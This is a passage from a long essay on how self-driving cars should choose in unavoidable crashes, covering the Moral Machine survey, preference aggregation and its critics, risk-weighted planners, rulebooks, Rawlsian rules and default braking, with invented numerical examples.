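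2. **Learn each person's preferences.** An option is a list of features, *x*, such as the number and ages of the victims. Each person has a list of weights, *β*, and the average score that person gives the option is *μ* = *β* · *x*, the sum of each feature times its weight. Actual scores vary randomly around this average, so the person prefers option *a* to option *b* with probability Φ(*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *a* scores one point higher on average, the person chooses it about 84 per cent of the time.
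3. **Summarize.** The system averages everyone's weights into a single list.
4. **Choose.** In a new crash, the car scores each available option with the averaged weights and selects the highest. It does this only if it has no way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the last step gives a result that common voting rules would accept. If *a* has a higher average score than *b*, then any ranking that puts *a* above *b* is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. So a voting rule that treats all options alike, and never penalizes an option for moving up in the rankings, cannot select *b* and reject *a*. The team therefore didn't have to choose between, for example, plurality and a rule that gives points for every place in a ranking.

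However, this proof uses imaginary voters generated from the averaged weights, and real voters might choose differently. Suppose a car can save either three adults or two children, and three people have the following invented weights.

| | Weight per person saved | Extra weight per child | Score for three adults | Score for two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
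| Second voter | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Third voter | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Two of the three would save the adults, but the system saves the children because the third voter's preference is so strong. Some people may think strong preferences should count for more, but then the system isn't simply following the majority.

Later researchers extended the method and examined its weaknesses. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), for example, proposes efficiency conditions that a good voting rule should meet. Researchers have also given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models.

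Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) criticised the averaging step most directly, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* They modelled a population with a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same weights. If we draw each group's weights as an arrow, the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. When options are sampled evenly from all directions, groups whose arrows are at right angles disagree on half of all choices, and groups with opposite arrows disagree on all of them.

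In this model, a minority of 30 per cent gets its way in fewer than 30 per cent of disputes, and its share falls as the two groups disagree more. It gets its way in about 26 per cent of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, and in only about 13 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart.

The problem gets worse when people answer strategically. If the majority knows what the minority will report, it can exaggerate its weights in the opposite direction until the average matches what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups' strategies settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, no such pattern exists. People playing an online game may have had little reason to answer strategically, but they would have more reason to if they knew their answers would control real cars.

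The alternatives also have faults. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority always wins, even when everyone is honest. Adopting the weights of one randomly chosen person gives each group a chance proportional to its size, but it ignores everyone else and leaves a serious decision to luck. Feffer and colleagues suggest that such systems may also need a way for people to debate their competing values.

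### A wish for equal treatment

The Moral Machine website gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had hidden a common preference. Their first study had 2,352 participants in Britain and the United States. One group had to choose which kind of person a car should save, while the other could also choose to treat the lives of both kinds equally.

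The third option did not mention killing, so a second study, with 843 Americans, reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. The percentages below come from both studies.

| Choice | Chose this side when forced | Chose equal treatment, first study | Chose equal treatment, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save women over men | 87.7 | 97.9 | 92.6 |
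| Save the young over the old | 96.1 | 77.3 | 61.1 |
| Save more people over fewer | 99.6 | 39.7 | 17.9 |

In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One used only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Nearly 90 per cent chose the first car.

Forced choices can also make a weak preference look strong. Bigman and Gray asked about one factor at a time, and almost 88 per cent of people chose to save women. On the Moral Machine, where other factors varied too, the share was only about 56 per cent. For many people, gender may be little more than a tie-breaker, used when the options don't differ in any other way.

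Awad and colleagues replied that the wording of the third option had made it attractive. They pointed out that someone could describe the same policy as a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". On half the questions, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points from the first study to the second. They also argued that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored age when choosing, and that the age effect would have disappeared if millions had done so.

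After finishing a session, visitors to the website could also adjust a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and legal crossers remained strong. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, the most common answer was equal treatment, which fits the small effects in the main data. The clear exception was social status, where people's choices had favoured high-status characters but their most common slider answer was equal treatment.

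Paulo and colleagues are not fully convinced by the sliders, because each one started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, and people may have left it near there to stay consistent. Paulo and colleagues also find "equal treatment" ambiguous, since it could mean ignoring people's features or choosing at random. A car that chose at random between a large group and a small one would kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted to save fewer people.

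The two teams agree more than it first appears. Both find that people don't want cars to take status into account, and the evidence for a real preference about gender is weak. They still disagree about age, which 61 per cent of respondents wanted cars to ignore even when the question's wording was less favourable to that answer. A designer therefore shouldn't treat the age effect of 0.49 as a public demand to save children first.

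### Features that should not be options

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objects to asking about some features at all. If a question describes two people only as a doctor and a homeless person, the respondent has nothing else to use and may conclude that occupation matters. Jaques thinks such questions suggest that these features are morally relevant and invite people to express their biases. The categories are also weak evidence of anyone's contribution to society, and a car couldn't reliably recognize them anyway.

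Awad and colleagues say that by "social value" they meant how people commonly perceive the characters, and that they don't endorse valuing some humans above others. This clarifies their position but doesn't change the options visitors had. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made visitors choose between black and white characters. The answers might have revealed racial bias, but nobody should infer from them that the public wants racist cars.

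Jaques mainly argues that a rule in a car's software should be judged as a policy. The rule applies to every car that uses it, so the designer should ask what kind of world it would create. If every car swerved away from children and towards the elderly, children could run about safely in a supermarket car park, but old people would be in constant danger there and would lose access to a public place. A rule against hitting pedestrians in the road, even if the car must swerve onto the pavement, would make the road the safer place to walk. A rule that sacrifices jaywalkers would in effect punish a minor offence with death.

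The car park example is exaggerated, because a car moving at parking speed can nearly always stop, and the rule would apply only when it couldn't. But even a small extra risk, repeated across millions of cars, would fall on the same people every time. Someone clicking through crashes one at a time has no reason to think about this.

Researchers can still vary features that ought to make no difference, because doing so helps them find bias. The gap between people's choices and their slider settings on social status is a useful result of this kind. The danger is that a designer will feed the answers into something like the voting system, which would turn the bias into a weight. A team using the voting system should at least remove such features from the list before learning anyone's preferences. German guidelines on automated driving had already ruled out distinctions based on personal features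 in 2017.

### Public opinion and what is right

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project. In a 2020 article that Paulo and colleagues discuss, he compares it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. He thinks public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience, whereas the website collected thoughtless preferences from people playing a game. He also objects that it presented the killing of innocent road users as a matter of taste, although courts treat such killings with great care. In 1884, for instance, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy so that they and a third man could eat him.

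Paulo and colleagues reply that a legislature can change the law and may consider public preferences when it does, as long as it protects constitutional rights. The sailors also acted in an emergency, while regulators can decide about cars in advance. Philosophers have no proven advantage over the public. Studies by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found no level of philosophical expertise that reduced the influence of wording and order on people's moral judgments.

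These replies defend asking the public, but they don't show that the public's answers are correct. If philosophers' judgments are no more reliable than other people's, both may be unreliable. For anyone who shares Königs's distrust of intuitions about crashes, collecting 40 million of them doesn't make them more trustworthy. The objection is therefore strong against the voting system, which relies only on preferences when the law gives no answer. LaCroix's complaint about surveys applies to it for the same reason.

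The best defence of the Moral Machine holds even if the public's answers are wrong. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work would be useless if people disliked the result and refused to use the cars. Policymakers may decide against giving children priority, but they should then be ready to explain why and expect a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult. In the manuscript version of the paper, Awad and colleagues hope the experiment will lead governments to organize inclusive public consultations. They add that preferences may change once real cars start killing identifiable people.

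This is a good reason to find out what people think, but it calls for a somewhat different survey. To predict a backlash, a government needs a representative sample, the reasons behind the answers, and some idea of whether people would accept a policy they hadn't chosen. Asking people to choose between two pictures provides little of this information.

### Letting people question the dilemma

The philosopher Peter Danielson ran a much smaller survey that asked for reasons. Participants considered an automated train that was heading for five people and could turn onto a track with one person. They answered yes, no or neutral to turning it, and had to write a reason or support someone else's. Across the whole survey, 826 people took part in groups averaging 53, so each person could read the most popular reasons in their group.

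Only 37 per cent said that the train should turn, compared with about 90 per cent in an earlier survey with a human bystander. Many participants refused to accept the choice. Some of the most popular reasons were that the train should stop, or that its designers should have given it a way to stop. Participants also blamed the people on the tracks, in one popular reason for turning the train and another against it. Counting only the yes and no answers would have hidden these reasons and the fact that people on opposite sides sometimes agreed about what mattered.

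Danielson compared the results with those of a survey about a human bystander, which one of his students had run on the same platform. Almost half of those participants also supported a reason that assumed the problem away, so wishful thinking wasn't limited to questions about machines. But nobody in the student's survey blamed the victims. Danielson later added to the original survey a question about a driverless car that accidentally killed a child. Most participants who answered it held some human responsible, often the parents and sometimes the child or the car's maker.

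The evidence is tentative. Danielson used convenience samples, later participants could see what earlier ones had written, and the two train surveys differed in their other questions. The low support for turning the train may also be partly due to the neutral option, which the earlier bystander survey may not have offered. Unlike the Moral Machine, the method also can't estimate the effect of a factor.

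Danielson's participants brought up factors missing from the Moral Machine's list of nine, such as whether the designers should have prevented the emergency and whether the victims had put themselves in danger, which the Moral Machine covered only through jaywalking. A team could begin with open questions to collect such factors, remove those it cannot defend, and then vary the rest in a larger survey. The survey should still let people reject the question, because an objection that the train needed better brakes, for example, gives the designers something they can act on.

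## Turning factors into a rule for choosing

After a team has collected its factors and removed the ones it can't defend, it still needs a way to rank the paths, because the planner has to pick one.

### Costs and constraints

Planners commonly combine constraints with costs. A constraint removes a path from consideration, for example because the car cannot turn that sharply. A cost makes a path less attractive without ruling it out. The planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe uses both:

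1. It generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and speed.
2. It estimates the risk that each path brings to each road user.
3. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner considers only the highest level that has any paths in it.
4. It adds up the costs of risk, lost time and discomfort for each remaining path, and takes the cheapest.
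5. A moment later, it starts again.

In an emergency where every path exceeds the limit on risk, the planner drops the limit, ignores time and comfort, and compares the paths on risk alone. If the limit were absolute, the car would have no permitted path.

Engineers have to decide how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth before they can add risk and lost time together. That decision affects every journey. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes braking, following distances and passing cyclists as moral choices about how much risk different road users bear.

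### One crash, three paths

In this invented example, a cyclist has fallen in front of a car that is going too fast to stop in time. The car can brake in its lane, swerve left into a barrier, perhaps still clipping the cyclist, or swerve right onto the pavement, where a pedestrian is standing. The table gives each person's chance of dying.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Highest |
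|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Swerve left | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Swerve right | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The car swerves right if the rule is to minimize total risk, swerves left if the rule is to minimize the highest risk to any one person, and brakes if the rule is to stay in lane. So people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what the car should do.

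Suppose the designers add a factor that treats harm the car does by swerving as worse than harm it allows to someone already in its path. (Thomson would deny that a driver who runs the cyclist over has merely allowed the death, but many people would still see a difference.) They count all harm on a swerving path *w* times as much, so the totals become 0.32 for braking, 0.26*w* for left and 0.22*w* for right. The right swerve has the lowest total until *w* reaches 0.32 ÷ 0.22, or about 1.45, and above that the car brakes.

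So a team that agrees only that doing harm is worse than allowing it has not yet decided what the car should do in this crash. With a weight of 1.4, the car does what it would have done if the team had rejected the factor, but with a weight of 1.5 it stays in its lane, as it would under a strict rule to do so.

A constraint needs a numerical limit too. If no one may face a risk above 0.25, the car can't brake in lane but may swerve either way. A limit of 0.18 allows only the left swerve, and a limit of 0.15 rules out every option.

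### Priorities instead of weights

Engineers can avoid weights by putting the factors in order, so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a system of this kind at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars. Each rule scores a path by how badly the path violates it, for example by how long the car would exceed the speed limit. Developers can leave some rules unranked at first and settle their order later.

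Suppose the first rule in the invented crash is to protect people on the pavement. Braking and swerving left both satisfy it, since neither endangers the pedestrian. The car then swerves left if the second rule protects the cyclist, or brakes if it protects the passenger.

Censi and colleagues tested the effect of changing the order. They made a planner register two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to brake and a slower impact. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked above avoiding collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and had a faster collision with a vehicle that was coming the wrong way.

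A strict order is also an extreme kind of weighting, since the smallest gain under a higher rule outweighs any loss under a lower one. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They thought regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities on safety and liability after a public debate.

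### Maximizing the lowest chance of survival

Leben's rule also has no weights to set. It compares everyone's chances of survival and chooses the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. The blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) explains how the rule handles ties. The car sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest, and if the actions tie on every figure, it chooses at random. In the invented crash there is no tie, and the rule selects the left swerve, where the lowest chance of survival is 0.84.

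The justification comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept if they didn't know what their position in society would be. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Leben (2017) adopts Rawls's assumption that self-interested people in that situation would make the worst outcome as good as possible.

In the post's worked example, four pedestrians each have a 5 per cent chance of surviving if the car slows down but stays on course, and the passenger has a 1 per cent chance if it swerves into a wall. Anyone the car spares has a 99 per cent chance. Under the rule, the car slows down, because 5 per cent is better than 1 per cent. Slowing down would kill about 3.8 people on average, compared with about 1.0 for swerving. The choice would be the same with 400 pedestrians, but swapping the 1 and 5 per cent would reverse it.

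Leben replies that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if followed consistently, and that this result may seem acceptable to someone who doesn't know which of the five they will be. The second reply is doubtful. A person with an equal chance of being any of the five would have about a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car slowed down, and about 79 per cent if it swerved. Only someone who cared only about the worst case would choose slowing down. The rule has no explicit weights, but its absolute priority for the worst-placed person depends on assuming that people are this cautious. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection to Rawls in 1975.

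The rule could also reward people for being fragile, since the person least likely to survive gets the most protection. Leben thinks this would hardly discourage anyone from taking precautions, because such crashes are rare and precautions help in all the others. Keeling (2018) rejected the proposal in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Later, in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, de Moura, Chatila and Evans gave one decision algorithm Rawlsian, utilitarian and egalitarian policies, each reflecting a different view of fairness.

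### Distributing risk

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles in one cost function. Their planner uses a neural network to predict where other road users will go, then calculates the probability of hitting each one. It estimates the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using the masses and speeds of both parties, the angle of the collision and the area of impact. The team fitted these estimates to American crash reports and left out age and gender. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm.

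The cost of a path's risk has four parts:

- the average risk per road user;
- the average difference in risk between any two road users;
- the worst harm that could befall anyone, however unlikely it is;
- a reduction for risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

In the invented crash, somebody could die on every path, so the third part is the same for all of them. Leben's rule distinguishes between the paths because it compares the chances of the worst-placed people, which the third part leaves out. If nobody is responsible for the danger, the choice depends on the first two parts. The right swerve has the lowest average risk, at 0.073 compared with 0.087 for the left, but the left swerve has the lowest average difference, at 0.107 compared with 0.127. With equal weights, the left swerve is chosen because its total is lower,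 at 0.193 compared with 0.200. The right swerve is chosen if the average risk has more than one and a half times the weight of the differences.

Responsibility could change the result again. If the cyclist had ignored a red light and the designers counted the cyclist's risk at half its value, the total for braking would fall from 0.32 to 0.17, and braking would have the lowest total risk.

Equal weights can lead the planner to make everyone worse off for the sake of equality. Imagine a fourth path on which each of the three people has a 0.18 chance of dying. Because the risks are equal, the first two parts add up to 0.18, and this path beats the left swerve's 0.193. Yet all three people would be safer if the car swerved left. A team could prevent this by rejecting any path that is worse for everyone than another available path.

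Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner substantially lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, however, the harm to other road users as a whole was about the same under both planners, though this comparison rests on few crashes. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so the team left responsibility out of the test.

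They used equal weights only as an example. They think the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a social consensus, and they suggest user studies as the next step. Such studies would face the same difficulties as the Moral Machine survey and the voting system built on it.

### Risk from other people's perspectives

An automated car may calculate that overtaking through another driver's blind spot is almost certainly safe, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that earlier planners, including Geisslinger's, estimate risk only from the car's perspective. Their own planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do.

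Their criticism is partly overstated. They say that Geisslinger and colleagues don't allow for a collision harming one party more than the other, but the harm formula does. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change in speed of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. Their point about uncertainty does seem to be new.

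The inputs to the 2026 planner are the predicted positions, directions and speeds of everyone nearby, with a margin of error for each. It searches for the steering and speed commands with the lowest total cost, within the physical limits of the car. The cost covers departures from the planned route and speed, position on the road, abrupt control and risk. The user chooses one of three ways to measure risk:

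- **Egoistic:** the risk from the car's own perspective.
- **Altruistic:** the risk from the perspectives of the other road users.
- **Collective:** the average of these two.

The team tested 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a highway. In one T-junction example, the egoistic car turned before another vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective cars waited. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting had the highest overall risk because it put the car itself in so much danger.

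These percentages come from the planner's own measure of risk, not from counts of injuries. The simulated traffic again didn't react to the car. The team also had to assign the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are at an early stage.

The engineers also choose the relative weights of risk, progress and comfort. The collective setting gives a unit of risk to the car the same weight as a unit of risk to anyone else. It therefore resembles the rule of minimizing total risk and gives no extra priority to the worst-placed person. The severity estimate in the tests depends on speeds and points of impact but not on the number of people in a vehicle, so a full bus would count no more than an empty one.

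### Learning from two people's preferences

Another 2026 system takes most of its weights from human feedback. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, designed a component that would take over when braking can't prevent a collision, and either keep the car on course or swerve left or right. Its input is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. Training works as follows:

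1. Two people with no formal training in ethics compare pairs of simulated outcomes and pick the more ethical one.
2. A reward model learns to give each action a score that predicts their choices. The predicted probability that they prefer *A* to *B* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)), where *R* is the score. If *A* scores one point higher, the probability is about 73 per cent.
3. The component learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The learned score has a weight of 0.7, and a fixed reward for basic safety has a weight of 0.3.

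The team wrote 200 scenarios and used 40 for testing. They counted how often the component chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. Trained with human feedback, it did so in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. Without the feedback, it peaked at 90.3 per cent during training, which isn't strictly comparable with a test result. The component trained on feedback never swerved left, although swerving left minimized casualties in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have chosen the casualty-minimizing action more often.

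Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice and inaction to minimizing casualties, and that the component learned this preference faithfully. Their evidence is weak. A reluctance to act doesn't explain why the component swerved right but never left. They also report that the learned reward levelled off while the true casualty measure kept getting worse, which they attribute to the reward model fitting noise in the preferences. With only two raters, they can't separate the raters' moral views from that noise.

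They trained a second version they call Kantian, for which the correct answer was always to stay on course. It learned this perfectly, but they treat the result only as a check that the training worked.

The team chose the 0.7 and 0.3, but nobody decided how much a passenger should count against a pedestrian. The weight the component gives each came from two people's answers and from chance effects of training.

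### Weights that nobody chose

Planners trained for ordinary driving can acquire moral weights in the same way, even if their makers never consider a dilemma. Many researchers train and test planners with NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving scenes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for its original score:

Score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) ÷ 12

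NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for not coming close to a collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero in either NC or DAC makes the whole score zero, while TTC, EP and C can compensate for one another.

*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner on these measures. In every training scene, a simulator scores 8,192 possible paths, and the planner learns which kinds of path go with high scores. An at-fault collision scores 0 on the first measure if the car hits another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Hitting one person therefore scores the same as hitting five. A collision that isn't the car's fault doesn't lower the score on this measure. If every path leads to an at-fault collision with a road user, they all score 0, and the planner still selects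 one even though the overall score doesn't distinguish between them.

The benchmark's designers wanted to compare planners and may not have meant the score's priorities as a moral position, but a planner trained on the score can still learn them. Li and colleagues warn that biases and blind spots in the training signal can carry over into the car's behaviour. They have found one such technical error, in which gaps between neighbouring areas on the map make the simulator record that a car has left the road when it hasn't.

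A later version of the score also depends on how human drivers behaved. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes a filter that removes a penalty whenever the human driver in the recording scored zero on the same measure. This is reasonable if the driver had to cross a line to get around an obstacle, but it also excuses the planner if the driver was careless.

A good overall score can hide a change in weights. Li and colleagues varied the weights their planner uses to choose its final path. When they doubled the weight on avoiding near-collisions, the near-collision measure rose from 96.0 to 96.8 and the collision measure from 98.8 to 99.0, while progress fell from 90.1 to 89.0. The overall score was 92.8 both times, so someone comparing only the totals would have no reason to prefer the safer planner.

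### Finding hidden weights

Designers can look for hidden weights by giving the planner paired cases and finding where its choice changes. Suppose they block the left path in the invented crash, so the car has to brake or swerve right. Braking has a total risk of 0.32. Swerving has a risk of 0.02 to the passenger and cyclist, plus the risk to the pedestrian, which the designers vary.

A planner that minimizes total risk will swerve as long as the pedestrian's risk is below 0.30. Suppose this one swerves only when that risk is below 0.15. It may be weighting all harm on the swerving path by about 1.9 (0.32 ÷ 0.17), or it may be weighting only the pedestrian's risk, by 2 (0.02 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.32). The designers can find out which by replacing the pedestrian with a second cyclist on the pavement. If the threshold rises to 0.30, the extra weight was on pedestrians. If it stays at 0.15, the extra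 weight was probably on swerving or leaving the road.

This test assumes that the designers can estimate the risks themselves, because a learned planner may not calculate them. The designers would have to vary speeds and distances in a simulator and work out the chances of death separately.

Designers can also measure who bears the risk over many ordinary journeys. Tolksdorf and colleagues recorded the risk from every perspective even when their planner used only one, and a team could do the same for a planner whose weights it doesn't know. The results may not match the planner's stated purpose. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares selfish, ethical and standard versions of learned planners. The selfish version considered only risk to the car, but it exposed other road users to less risk than the standard version,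 whose reward ignored how risk was distributed.

Neither method shows that a planner uses the same weights everywhere. The planner might give pedestrians twice the weight of cyclists at 30 kilometres an hour and the same weight at 50, or weight them differently after dark. Designers therefore have to repeat the tests at different speeds, in different light and on different kinds of road.

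## Acting when there is no agreed answer

A team can find out how its planner weighs pedestrians against passengers and still disagree about how it should weigh them. Because the cars are already on the road, designers who use dilemmas only to structure deliberation have to decide what a car should do before the deliberation ends.

### Why a car cannot abstain

A car that is about to crash has to do something even if its designers have not agreed on what it should do, whereas a philosopher can leave the question of the bystander at the switch open and a language model can decline to answer it. Leaving the car's planner unchanged is also a choice that puts someone at risk. In the example of the fallen cyclist, if the team cannot agree on a rule and the unchanged planner brakes in its lane, the cyclist has a 30 per cent chance of dying, the same as if the team had chosen braking on principle.

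A team that releases driving software in effect adopts a policy for every car that uses it, even if nobody discussed cyclists. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) starts from the similar point that the cars can't be completely safe, so someone has to program them for crashes. If a designer only lists considerations, the choice still gets made, but it depends on an accident of design or training, such as which two people happened to rate the training examples.

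LaCroix accepts much of this. He writes that when harm is inevitable, the vehicle "will need to make a decision". He adds that the problem arises even in cars that are not fully automated, because people react too slowly to help with a split-second moral decision. Yet he holds that dilemmas have no right answer, and he does not say how the car should choose.

LaCroix could reply that he was writing about validation. A benchmark built from survey answers can mislead people about a car's ethics even though the car has to do something, so the objection does not undermine his criticism of benchmarks. But he also rejects the most obvious way to act, which is to choose the least unethical option. In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues asked how autonomous systems could avoid unethical actions in general while making "justifiably unethical choices" in some circumstances. LaCroix answers that this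 presupposes we already know which choice is the least unethical. A designer who accepts both of his claims still has to program a choice but seems to have no grounds for any.

### Choosing without proof

A designer can have good grounds for a choice without proving that it is the only right one. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator equally badly. Nobody can show that either has the better claim, but a doctor can defend tossing a coin and can't defend picking the better-looking patient. Similarly, no moral fact makes the left the correct side of the road, but a country has to pick a side, and then everyone has a reason to keep to it.

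In the Hastings Center's *Imperfect Solutions to Driverless Car Dilemmas*, Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, says these crash dilemmas have no morally correct answer. Because the situation has no clear precedent, he wants a body of representative stakeholders to consider the possible solutions and recommend a norm, "however imperfect".

This doesn't avoid moral judgment. As Vice puts it, "There's no value-free way to determine what the autonomous car should do." Anyone who defends the coin toss has judged that patients' looks don't matter and that equal chances do. LaCroix could ask where those judgments come from. But they are at least judgments about procedures, which people can often agree on even when they disagree about a particular crash. Hardly anyone, for example, would defend a rule that the maker had to hide from the people it put at risk.

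Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that agreeing on how not to choose doesn't settle how to choose. They define impartiality as ignoring people's personal features. If a car will kill a woman by staying on course or a man by swerving, ignoring gender doesn't determine which of them it should hit. The car could stay on course, choose at random or alternate from one crash to the next, and all three rules would be impartial.

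Designers can also combine rules. In another of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, which kills only the child, or right, which kills only the mother. A rule of staying on course would kill both, and choosing at random among the three paths would kill both a third of the time. A rule of saving the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't specify a direction. Designers can therefore use that rule to exclude the path that kills both, then have the car choose at random between the other two.

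### What remains owed

Even a well-justified choice can leave somebody with a complaint. Williams argued that when two duties conflict, the one we don't act on does not disappear. If I discover that one of my beliefs is false, I have no reason to regret giving it up, but if I break one promise to keep a more important one, it makes sense to regret the broken promise and try to make up for it. Marcus concluded that, since we do some wrong in such conflicts whichever duty we act on, we ought to arrange our lives and institutions so that duties conflict less often.

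A car cannot feel regret or make amends, so that responsibility falls to the people who build and run it. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker is justified but still seems to owe the owner for the furniture. A car maker might likewise owe the cyclist's family an explanation and compensation without having to admit that its rule was wrong. Following Marcus, it should also investigate whether the car could have avoided the choice, for example by driving more slowly.

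Fairness can justify compensating the cyclist even if the car did the right thing and nobody was wronged. The cyclist was harmed by a policy that is supposed to benefit everyone on the road, and the others can share the loss.

### Braking in a straight line

The simplest way to select an act is a default rule, and the usual candidate is to brake as hard as possible without leaving the lane. Davnall defends it as the least risky response, because of how tyres work:

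1. A car can brake and turn only by means of the grip between its tyres and the road, and that grip is limited.
2. Turning uses up some of the grip. A car that swerves while braking therefore slows down less and hits things at a higher speed.
3. If braking and turning together demand more grip than there is, the tyres start to slide. Sliding tyres usually grip less than rolling ones, so the car may spin.
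4. A spinning car is less likely to hit things head-on, and side impacts are more dangerous. In figures that Davnall cites, a driver's risk of dying in an impact at 40 miles an hour is 17 per cent from the front and 85 per cent from the side.

Speed also affects pedestrians' risk of dying. In research Davnall cites, that risk was more than twice as high at 50 kilometres an hour as at 40, and more than five times as high as at 30.

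Justifying a swerve would require information that the car probably can't get. Its sensors may not detect people standing behind other people, and they can't reliably measure how frail someone is. It also can't predict which way a frightened child will jump. Cameras and databases could supply some of this information, but only by constantly monitoring everyone on the street. Davnall concludes that a car in a single-vehicle crash doesn't face a real dilemma, because one of its options is controlled and the other is not.

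The physics favours braking less strongly at high speed. Ignoring any delays, a car that can brake or turn at up to 7 metres per second squared needs about 45 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour. If it used all its grip to turn, it could move two metres sideways while travelling about 19 metres forward, so it could steer around some people it would hit if it braked. Davnall would answer that the car then has no grip left for braking and hits whatever is beside the road at nearly full speed. That is a strong answer on a crowded street, but it doesn't show that braking is always less risky.

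For crashes with several vehicles, Davnall makes the weaker claim that an emergency stop is good enough to be worth considering. If a truck is coming straight at the car, stopping does little to soften the impact. If a tarpaulin blows into the lane while a truck is following too closely, braking hard could cause a worse crash than driving into the tarpaulin.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also wants regulators to make braking the default, partly because philosophers are deadlocked over why redirecting a threat is permissible when pushing someone into its path is not. Hölzer thinks we can either keep looking for an explanation or abandon the intuition and stop treating redirection as an option. Hölzer notes that Thomson took the second course in 2008. But Thomson did so only for bystanders, not for drivers. The deadlock itself doesn't favour braking either, since people who can't explain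 why a car may swerve into one person may not be able to explain why it may run over five.

The main drawback of any default is that it ignores the details of the case. In the crash with the fallen cyclist, braking has the highest total risk of the three paths, at 0.32 against 0.22 for swerving right. Over 100 such crashes, braking by default would lead to about ten more deaths than swerving right. A team could allow exceptions when the difference is large, but it would then need the weights that the default was supposed to make unnecessary.

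### Protecting people who are out of the way

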